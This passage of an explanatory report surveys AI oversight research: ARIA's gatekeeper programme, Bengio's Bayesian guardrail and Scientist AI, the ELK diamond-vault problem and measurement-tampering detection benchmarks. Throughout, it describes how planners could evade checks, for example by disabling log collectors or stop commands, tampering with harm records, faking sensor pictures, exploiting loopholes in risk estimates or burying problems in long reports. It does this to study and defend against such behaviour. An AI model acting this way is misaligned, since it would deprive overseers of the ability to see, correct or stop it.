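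ARIA also changed its plans for applications. ARIA (2024) had planned a first phase of £5.4 million to find safety-critical uses for the gatekeeper and a second of £8.4 million to put it into service. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA later dropped the second phase for physical systems such as electricity grids, but let the existing projects finish.

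One funded application, SAILS, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for the gatekeeper. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. The page gives no measurements of safety or performance.

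Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new direction in May 2026. The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the falling chance of a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers. Dalrymple had hoped to persuade governments and companies that the safe route would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. In his simplified game-theoretic model, competitors would then have good reason to wait for it together.

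The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall for links between critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control. In the current funding call, a separate team attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses.

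There is some precedent for this in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Similar methods could protect the software behind logs, access rights and stop commands. But proving that a firewall is secure is different from predicting what a dispatch plan will do to a national grid, the kind of problem the gatekeeper was originally meant to solve.

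### Can a proof say anything about the physical world?

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious AI threats involve people and physical environments. He expects guarantees about physical behaviour to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods.

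One of Dickson's examples is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to check that the program would not fail because of certain internal errors. The verification did not guarantee that the parachute would open or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to roughly 40%.

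He also considers the proposal to screen DNA sequences for harm before a machine makes them. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating trillions of cells for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The simulation would also need detailed starting data, and mapping a millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes.

This criticism is convincing when a specification covers every way a sequence could cause harm, and the 2024 paper includes an example close to that. But the paper also proposes a much narrower guarantee, that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. A verifier could establish something like this by comparing sequences with a list, without simulating a human body. It would still miss a dangerous sequence that was not on the list.

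Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection in three ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

The second reply is the weakest. A dangerous AI only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, and it can correct mistakes as it goes, while a verifier has to rule out every unacceptable outcome in advance, using a model that people can audit. The AI might also have learned to predict in ways that nobody can turn into readable equations. The first reply is sound, but if the model is uncertain enough, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful plan.

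The disagreement is partly about what to call a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4%. Dickson considers bridge calculations estimates, not guarantees, and argues that supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly want proofs that failure is impossible, but the 2024 paper explicitly accepts bounds on the probability of failure. If a bound depends on an uncertain model, the two sides may be using different words for the same number, though a bound that covers every case in the model is stronger than an estimate from past failures.

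In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates often claim too much. In his view, the guaranteed safe AI framework replaces one problem with another, because developers now have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

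The two methods work well together for oversight. An engineer listing threats might write down "the plan switches off the log collector", and the verifier could then check every plan for it.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that large neural networks are far too big for current verification tools. This is a serious problem for proving in advance how an AI will behave in every situation. It is less serious when a verifier checks one finished plan at a time, because the plan can be short even if the network that produced it has billions of parameters.

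Dickson expects that advanced AI will not help much with the modelling until it is too late. ARIA is now betting that AI can make proofs much easier to produce. Both could be right, because an AI that excels at proving theorems about software would still lack the measurements needed to model a grid or a human body. This is a good reason to begin with software, as Ammann does.

Dickson's objection is weaker for some oversight variables than for others. Access rights, log settings and the code that handles a stop command are already symbolic, so engineers can prove properties of them today. A spacecraft's radio link also depends on batteries, fuel and the direction of an antenna, so a guarantee would need physical models with generous safety margins. Even the software proofs assume the hardware works as modelled, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical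 behaviour of their memory chips.

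## A Bayesian guardrail that estimates the risk of harm

A proof in one world model gives little assurance if that model is wrong, and engineers often can't tell which of several models is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that uses all of them. It weights each model by how well it explains the data so far, calculates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm under each one, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They suggest it as a possible verifier for guaranteed safe AI.

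Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight. After every observation, the guardrail multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales all the weights so they add up to one. Harm is a yes-or-no event. Designers don't have to define it formally, but they need a source of data about when it happens, and the paper leaves building that source to future work.

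### Three hypotheses about one server

Suppose a planner proposes switching off a server in a data centre, and the operators count a gap in the logs as harm. The inventory is unreliable, so nobody is certain what the server does.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of a gap if the server goes off | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: nobody relies on the server | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
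| Backup: it runs the backup log collector | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| Collector: it runs the log collector itself | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

Using only the most likely hypothesis would put the risk at 0.1%. The weighted average, which is the sum of the last column, is 2.3%. A cautious rule from the 2024 paper uses the probability of harm under the hypothesis with the largest figure in the last column. Here that is the collector hypothesis, so the estimate is 90%.

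If the operators accept a risk of up to 1%, the guardrail allows the shutdown when it uses the most likely hypothesis, but blocks it when it uses the average or the cautious rule. At a limit of 5%, the average also allows it. The cautious rule blocks it at any limit below 90%.

Suppose the guardrail checks 1,000 decisions like this one, each about a different server, and the weights are accurate. About 20 of the servers run a log collector, 80 run a backup and 900 are idle. Switching them all off would cause about 23 gaps. Blocking every shutdown prevents those gaps but also stops 977 harmless shutdowns, or about 43 for each gap prevented. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if the harm from a gap is more than 43 times the benefit of a shutdown.

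If the weights are accurate, the average is the right figure for that comparison. The cautious rule is for operators who want to know how high the risk could be if a less likely but plausible hypothesis is true.

The operators can also gather more evidence before deciding, for example by watching the server's network traffic for an hour. If the server runs the collector, they have a 90% chance of seeing log records arrive. Under the other two hypotheses, they would see none. If they see none, the weight of the collector hypothesis falls from 0.02 to about 0.002. The average risk drops to 0.7%, which is within a 1% limit. The cautious estimate drops to 5%, because the backup hypothesis now has the largest product.

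### The bound for independent data

The paper's first bound assumes the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The list of hypotheses must be countable and include the true one with a prior weight above zero, and no two hypotheses may predict exactly the same data. Under these assumptions, the weight of the true hypothesis approaches one as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some point on, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

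To prove this, let w and p be the weight and harm probability of the hypothesis with the largest product, and let w\* and p\* be those of the true hypothesis. Then wp ≥ w\*p\*. Once the true hypothesis has the largest weight, w\* ≥ w, so w\*p ≥ wp ≥ w\*p\*, and therefore p ≥ p\*.

The theorem does not specify how much data this takes, and with less data the estimate can be far too low. If the server runs the collector, the hour of watching misses the log traffic one time in ten. When that happens, the cautious estimate falls to 5%, although the true risk is 90%.

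### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because the agent uses what it has learned to choose its next action. The paper's second bound drops the independence assumption. It still assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, but no longer that it ends up with the most weight.

The bound works because the true hypothesis is unlikely to lose nearly all of its weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues compare 1/w\*, where w\* is the true hypothesis's weight, to a share price that does not rise on average over time. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20, since otherwise investors could expect to profit by buying and waiting.

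The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk for any action.

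Suppose the three hypotheses about the server began with equal weights and the operators want 95% confidence. Then α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. With α at 0.016, the guardrail keeps the collector hypothesis while its weight is 0.02, and the estimate is 90%. After an hour without log traffic, the weight is 0.002, so the guardrail drops the hypothesis and the estimate falls to 5%. The permitted 5% chance of error includes the chance that the dropped hypothesis was true.

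A longer list of hypotheses requires a smaller α. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses at the start, α has to be below 0.00005, so a hypothesis with one twenty-thousandth of the weight can block an action. A simple hypothesis may fit all the data and still predict that a harmless action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how often such hypotheses would block harmless actions, but they suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

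### The exploding slot machine

To test these rules, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features that are on the list, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of one. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and all have the same prior weight.

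The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, but the machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a set limit. That limit is about equal to the best arm's average reward in a typical game, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 turns and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several limits on acceptable risk. One guardrail used the true risk, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. It allowed almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many at 10%. This is unsurprising, since a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would give a 93% chance of an explosion.

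The weighted average prevented every explosion at low limits and allowed many at higher ones, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold in this game, was very cautious. The rule for dependent data rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it rarely rejected anything when α was close to one, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the weighted average, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer it.

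Most of the settings at which the rule was usable were also outside the theorem's guarantee. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the theorem guarantees that the estimate will be high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α reaches about 0.001. In another 10,000 episodes, where the agent picked arms at random with no guardrail, the estimates at larger values of α were high enough much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But they were usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. Most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions, where a high estimate is least important.

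The game also favoured all the guardrails, because the true hypothesis was always on the list and a computer could calculate all 1,024 weights exactly.

### Lost oversight as a harm

In the server example, the most likely hypothesis is that nobody relies on the machine, so a single checking model built on that hypothesis would approve the shutdown. The guardrail can block it because one plausible hypothesis connects the server to the log records. Keeping several hypotheses therefore relaxes the second condition for detecting an oversight effect. The correct causal path from the plan to the logs only has to appear in one hypothesis with enough weight, and the operators don't have to know in advance which one.

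This doesn't help if every hypothesis leaves out logging. Ten thousand hypotheses that disagree about customer demand and power use would all predict no effect on the records, so the highest estimate of harm to the records would still be zero. A long list can have such a gap if one team or one language model wrote all of it, for the same reason that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

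The main assumption behind both bounds then fails, because the true hypothesis is missing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin with only two hypotheses, one that it lands heads 60% of the time and the other that it does so 40% of the time. The weights keep swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. An operator could notice those swings. But in the data centre, the hypotheses might predict load and power use perfectly, so the data would give no sign that the true hypothesis was missing.

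The definition of harm matters just as much. If only a loss of service to customers counts as harm, the guardrail could approve the shutdown even under the collector hypothesis, which predicts that logging will stop.

A plan might also tamper with the data on harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in the meaning of "harm". Under one, it means that harm has occurred, and under the other, that somebody has recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, both hypotheses predict the same data, so no amount of it can favour the correct one. After the first successful tampering, the data would favour the wrong one, because the records would show no harm.

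The rule for dependent data has an advantage here because, with α small enough, it very probably keeps both hypotheses for as long as the records are accurate. If the hypothesis about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, whereas a weighted average might let it through. For example, if that hypothesis had a weight of 0.05 and gave tampering a 90% probability of harm, while the other gave it zero, the weighted average would be 4.5% and the cautious estimate would be 90%.

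### The Scientist AI

Nobody can list every hypothesis about the world and update the weight of each. In 2025, Bengio and a larger group of researchers proposed the Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own and could monitor AI agents. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal design.

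The guardrail is built around a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. The Predictor is trained to approximate a full Bayesian calculation, which averages over possible causal models according to their weights. In the server example, an exact Predictor would return 2.3%, whereas the cautious rule gives 90%. For safety-critical decisions, the 2026 paper relies on safety margins and on withholding approval when the approximation might be poor.

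The training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record of what a particular source said. For example, if a manual states that operators can always stop an agent, the data record only that the manual says so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This could help with oversight, because an agent can write a false entry in an approval log. The Predictor would treat the entry only as evidence about whether somebody gave approval.

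The guardrail compares the risk of an action with the risk of doing nothing. It converts each risk p to odds, p / (1 − p), and blocks the action if it would multiply the odds of harm by more than a set factor. If leaving the server on carries a 0.1% risk of a gap in the records, switching it off multiplies the odds by about 23.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same idea to deciding whether to release an answer. In its hypothetical example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it.

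A guardrail that compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing can approve useful repairs. Restarting a broken log collector might carry a 2% risk of losing records, while leaving it alone carries a 20% risk. A fixed 1% limit would block the restart even though it lowers the risk. However, small increases can add up if each action is compared only with the situation just before it. If each of ten approved actions raises the odds of losing oversight by 10%, together they raise them by a factor of 2.6. Designers could catch this by also comparing the current risk with a fixed starting point.

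### What LawZero has built and measured

LawZero's published work up to late 2026 consists mainly of designs and mathematical arguments. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. The paper's press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the team proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

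In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the models processed a particular sentence. They either switched off part of the activity or added random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have switched off activity in this way during training, and they sometimes add random noise when running a finished model. The researchers therefore discuss whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is being trained. The finding may matter for safety tests, but the experiment doesn't measure how many harmful actions a guardrail would catch, and LawZero does not appear to have published such a measurement.

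*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing AI models. That month, Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. The Canadian and German governments have committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026.

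### Can anyone compute the weights?

Exact Bayesian calculations are impossible for hypotheses that cover much of the real world. The cautious rules add to the difficulty because the guardrail must search for the most alarming plausible hypothesis each time an agent proposes an action. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the hypotheses' weights in advance, to make each decision quick. They also suggest using partial hypotheses, much as people imagine a few ways a plan could go wrong without a complete theory of the world.

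The network's approximation can be wrong about the hypothesis that matters most to the risk estimate. If the network gave the collector hypothesis a weight of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the average risk would fall to 0.7%, just as it did after an hour without log traffic, but nobody would have watched the server. An agent that searches for actions with a low estimated risk will tend to find errors like this one. Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

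The 2026 paper addresses a different worry, that imperfect training might give the Predictor hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that approximation errors do not by themselves reward the Predictor for influencing the world. They may be right, but an agent can exploit an accidental error as easily as a deliberate one. Their safety argument excludes accidental errors caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, which could include a hidden log collector.

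### Can people rely on a predictor without goals?

A predictor could have goals that its designers never intended. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor trained on the real-world results of its answers could likewise learn to influence events to make its predictions come true. LawZero therefore wants to train its predictor only on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after anyone uses its predictions.

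This rules out some ordinary engineering practices. If a company runs two versions of the guardrail for a month and keeps the one with fewer reported incidents, it has selected a Predictor by its effects on the world. A version can reduce reported incidents by approving actions that disable reporting. Under LawZero's rules, the company could add the incident records to the data for a later training run, but it could not use them to choose between the two versions.

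Even without such a reward, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The 2026 paper bounds this probability by multiplying two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training score, before training favours any of them. The other is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

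Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and nothing in training favors producing them. They do not derive the two numbers from measurements of a trained system. The argument is weaker when one wrong answer is enough to cause harm. For example, a single underestimate could let an agent disable a stop command, but the paper's bound is meant for harms that need many wrong answers or very large errors.

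*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects to the proposed division of labour, arguing that a weaker guardrail cannot reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. But if the guardrail is as capable as the agent and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. Bengio accepts that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent, as quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

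One answer is that estimating a plan's risk is a different job from finding a plan. A planner may have to search through millions of plans, while the guardrail assesses only the one the planner proposes. Companies also have agents they want to keep using, but adding a guardrail would mean paying for two highly capable systems. The safety argument for the Predictor does not extend to an agent built around it.

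The same paper asks why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a second one to check its proposals. One reason, as the toxin example suggests, is that an honest answer can still help someone do harm.

A more difficult objection is that the Predictor's answers might not reflect everything its network has learned. In LawZero's design, an Explainer proposes written intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates the probability of each and uses them in its final answer, so people can inspect the reasoning. If the network has information that a log collector will stop working, the statements might reveal it. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may represent some things that can't be put into words, and neither the answer nor the explanation would reveal those.

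## Detecting plans that deceive the sensors or the overseer

A neural network can use information that never appears in its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows why this matters with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. People can end up with an empty vault and a picture of a diamond, even though the planner has a very good world model and they judge the predicted outcome of its plans.

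### The diamond vault

An AI runs a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors, locks and other devices for its owners to operate. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate some of these forecasts, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the planner searches for the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

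People can follow a simple sequence of actions, such as closing a door, but many sequences are too complicated to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a glass copy or feed the camera an old picture. If the predicted pictures look the same, people will rate the sequences the same. The planner can choose a deceptive sequence without intending to deceive, because freezing the picture may earn a good rating more reliably than fighting thieves.

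The owners could install more cameras, including some to watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because the owners would need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. A good enough copy of the diamond would also fool every camera at once.

### Why higher fidelity is not enough

A better predictor forecasts the fake picture more accurately, but people look only at the picture. Even a perfect forecast would show them a diamond, whether the plan keeps the diamond safe or fakes the picture.

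However, the predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast correctly that the camera will show an old picture, so it probably contains the information people need. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information with a "reporter", an extra output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

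Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal description of the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the forecast video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label such cases correctly. If someone mislabels one, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

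Writing the direct translator by hand would require finding where the predictor represents the diamond, and the predictor may have no single entry for it. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator would have to search all the points for a diamond and then match its position to a human category, such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A real neural network is unlikely to be organized this simply. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center identifies the core difficulty as this mapping between the AI's model of the world and a person's.

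Better training data help only up to a point. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator uses one of them to tamper with the camera and labels the result truthfully. An observer who thinks of only a few of the others sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer answers incorrectly, and training corrects it. But training might produce a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough person who checks all 100. That reporter would pass every test and still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

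AI assistants might teach people the missing physics so that they can label more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may discover useful patterns more efficiently than any process that ends with a person understanding them. The predictor could then still use patterns that the people labeling the cases don't understand.

They also consider penalising features that a human simulator would probably have. For each penalty, they describe a case in which the human simulator could still win:

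| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only the concepts in the question, not a whole model of human reasoning | Translating a very large predictor may be more complex than simulating a person |
| Computing time | It can reuse calculations the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may be cheap for the questions used in training |
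| Using late stages of the predictor's calculation | It doesn't need the finished video | It may be clear early on that nobody will notice a theft |
| Working with many different predictors | It fits only the predictor it translates | It can be built to give nonsense answers with every other predictor |
| Inconsistent answers across scenes | It describes one consistent world | It can learn to keep its answers consistent |

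Under the complexity penalty, raising the checking model's fidelity can make an honest reporter harder to obtain, because the direct translator may have to grow as the model becomes more detailed, while the human simulator stays the same size. For example, the rule for counting the people in a room is short if the model lists bodies, but much longer if it lists atoms.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method with a single plausible failure. Their counterexamples don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. They are more hopeful about the penalty on computing time, because they can't rule out a set of training questions on which answering by honest translation takes the least computing time.

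### Comparing the picture with the fact

Suppose engineers have a checking model that represents both the camera and the diamond. They simulate one plan that guards the diamond and another that fakes the camera's image.

| | Guarding plan | Faking plan |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows a diamond | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Diamond is present | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Camera shows a diamond that is gone | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

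Engineers can separate the plans by checking the last row, but not by checking the pictures, however many simulations they run. Let s be the probability that the camera shows a diamond, p the probability that the diamond is present, and D the probability of a false picture, in which the camera shows a diamond that is gone. A false picture requires the diamond to be absent, so D is at most 1 − p. The camera can show a real diamond with probability at most p, so the rest of s must come from false pictures, and D is at least s − p. These bounds put D at no more than 0.03 for the guarding plan and at least 0.94 for the faking plan, so any limit on D between those values separates them.

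The engineers could instead require the diamond to stay on its pedestal, but that would block a plan to move it to a bank. After the move, the camera would show an empty pedestal, which misleads nobody. A rule against false pictures lets people change their minds about where the diamond should be, as long as they can see where it is.

Like the Bayesian guardrail, the general test compares the plan with doing nothing. For every indicator that people rely on, the checking model calculates the probability that the indicator shows a good state when the real state is bad. The plan fails if

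D(plan) − D(nothing) > τ

where τ is the largest increase people will accept. Suppose that, if the AI does nothing, thieves leave a convincing copy on 10% of nights. The guarding plan lowers the probability of a false picture from 0.10 to 0.03 at most, and passes. The indicator doesn't have to be a camera. At FirstEnergy in 2003, it was a silent alarm system, and the real state was that a line had tripped.

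This comparison can miss plans that weaken oversight. Suppose a plan replays old footage but leaves the diamond alone. The diamond is still present with probability 0.97, so the probability that the footage gives a false picture is at most 0.03. The plan passes, although the owners would not see a theft if one happened.

To catch such a plan, the engineers can simulate it, remove the diamond from the simulated vault, and check what the camera shows. If the camera is replaying old footage, it will still show the diamond instead of an empty pedestal. The engineers should run the same test on the guarding plan. The diamond is missing 3% of the time and the camera gives a false picture at least 2% of the time, so the camera hides at least two of every three losses.

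All of this depends on the model's entry for the diamond. If that entry comes from a human simulator, it marks the diamond as present whenever the picture shows one, and the calculated probability of a false picture is zero under every plan. When programmers write the model themselves, as with the shadow copies that check evacuation agents, they define what each entry means. They could use the test today for logs, alarms and access rights. For a learned model, they first have to solve the problem of the reporter.

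### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) made the thought experiment testable. In the paper's diamond dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and the program then takes three measurements: the brightest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond.

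In one example, the protector overwrites two of the three measurements so that they always indicate a diamond, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond. All three measurements are positive even though the vault contains no diamond, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, which are simple enough that the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted programs, 10% of which are fake positives. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then had to separate real positives from fake ones without any labelled examples of successful tampering.

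Several methods use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. One probe learns from failed tampering. For example, if the hardness measurement indicates a diamond and the printed description doesn't, something has probably interfered with one of them. The probe learns to tell these contradictory cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also react to tampering that succeeds.

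Three other datasets apply the same structure to language and code. The table includes the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | What the measurements should reveal | AUROC for predicting the measurements | Results for detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Whether the vault contains a diamond | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
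| Stories | Whether an AI in a story really made its profit target, judged by three audits | 0.91 | The probe for failed tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition, judged by edits made to it | 0.75 | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Program correctness | Whether a program is correct, judged by test cases | 0.80 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

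Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how well the four methods worked on the diamond dataset. They write in the results section that none comes close to a probe trained on the correct answers, but in the discussion that the methods almost match it. The methods worked much less well on the other datasets, possibly because the last two contain no strong evidence of failed tampering.

These methods don't need the real measurements for the plan under test, so operators could use them before execution. But they were tested on fixed datasets, and nobody searched for tampering that would escape detection. A planner trained to produce good measurements would learn to avoid tampering attempts that fail, leaving few of them to train the probe on. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write partial attempts by hand, or train a separate model to tamper in a safe test environment.

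The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* also aims to separate forecasts of a safe diamond from forecasts of a fake picture. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for an unusual internal process behind an ordinary-looking output. The predictor may normally forecast a picture of a diamond because its internal state represents a diamond in the vault. If something else produces the same forecast, a detector might flag it, even if nobody can translate the predictor's internal state into words.

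*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this idea on two models, each trained to behave in two ways. Each model answered as well as it could when a question contained certain names, but used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. The detectors learned from normal behaviour on easy questions, then had to flag use of the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

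The best detector scored an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Both scores come from detectors that had seen unlabelled test questions during training. Detectors that had not seen them did somewhat worse, but their scores are the relevant ones when a plan could do permanent damage the first time it runs.

Even an AUROC of 0.936 can be too low for a safety check. Suppose the detector's scores for normal and abnormal cases follow bell curves of equal width. If operators accept false alarms on 1% of normal cases, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 catches about 43% of the abnormal ones, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 catches about 12%. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

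*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with the two reporters. Its method trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree about some of the new, unlabelled cases. With two classifiers, it finds the cases where they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. Ideally, one classifier tracks the diamond and the other tracks the picture. A few correct labels for the new cases can then show which is which.

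Daniels and colleagues report competitive performance on the measurement tampering benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. This is encouraging because earlier methods relied on those measurements as one of their clues. They describe their work as an early application with important limitations.

The method needs a lower bound on how often the two concepts disagree. In tests on six other datasets, a version that assumed at least 50% disagreement did poorly when the true rate was lower. Tampering could be rare enough to cause the same problem. If 10 plans in 1,000 tamper with the camera and engineers assume that at least 10% do, the method will train the classifiers to disagree on 100 plans, at least 90 of which do not tamper with it.

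Choosing between the classifiers is also hard when nobody can label any cases of successful tampering. Operators could avoid the choice by rejecting a plan if at least one classifier classifies the diamond as gone. This resembles the cautious rule in the Bayesian guardrail and likewise blocks some harmless plans.

### Two ways to model a person

The SmartVault's planner searches for forecasts that people will rate highly, so it optimises against a model of people as well as a model of the camera. Any check that relies on people to notice a problem also needs a model of what they will do.

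A predictive model estimates the most likely behaviour or the probability of each response. Alternatively, a model can allow any behaviour within a set, and the plan must then be safe for every behaviour in that set. This approach follows from Dalrymple and colleagues' principle that a world model should overestimate the range of possible outcomes where feasible.

Suppose a plan causes a fault on 8% of nights, and the fault does harm unless an operator responds to an alarm. Harm is allowed on at most 1% of nights.

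| Model of the operator | Highest probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Responds 95% of the time | 0.4% | Accept |
| Responds between 90% and 99% of the time | 0.8% | Accept |
| Responds between 70% and 99% of the time | 2.4% | Reject |
| May respond or not | 8% | Reject |

If operators respond 95% of the time, the last two verdicts are false alarms. But suppose the 95% figure comes from quiet nights, and this plan sets off forty minor alarms before the important one. If the response rate falls to 50%, the plan causes harm on 4% of nights. The predictive model accepts it, while the two widest models reject it.

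A planner can also find plans that rely on the predictive model's mistakes about people. If the model overestimates how carefully operators read long reports, the search will tend to favour plans that hide problems in them. The wider sets don't assume careful reading, so hiding a problem this way gives a plan no advantage.

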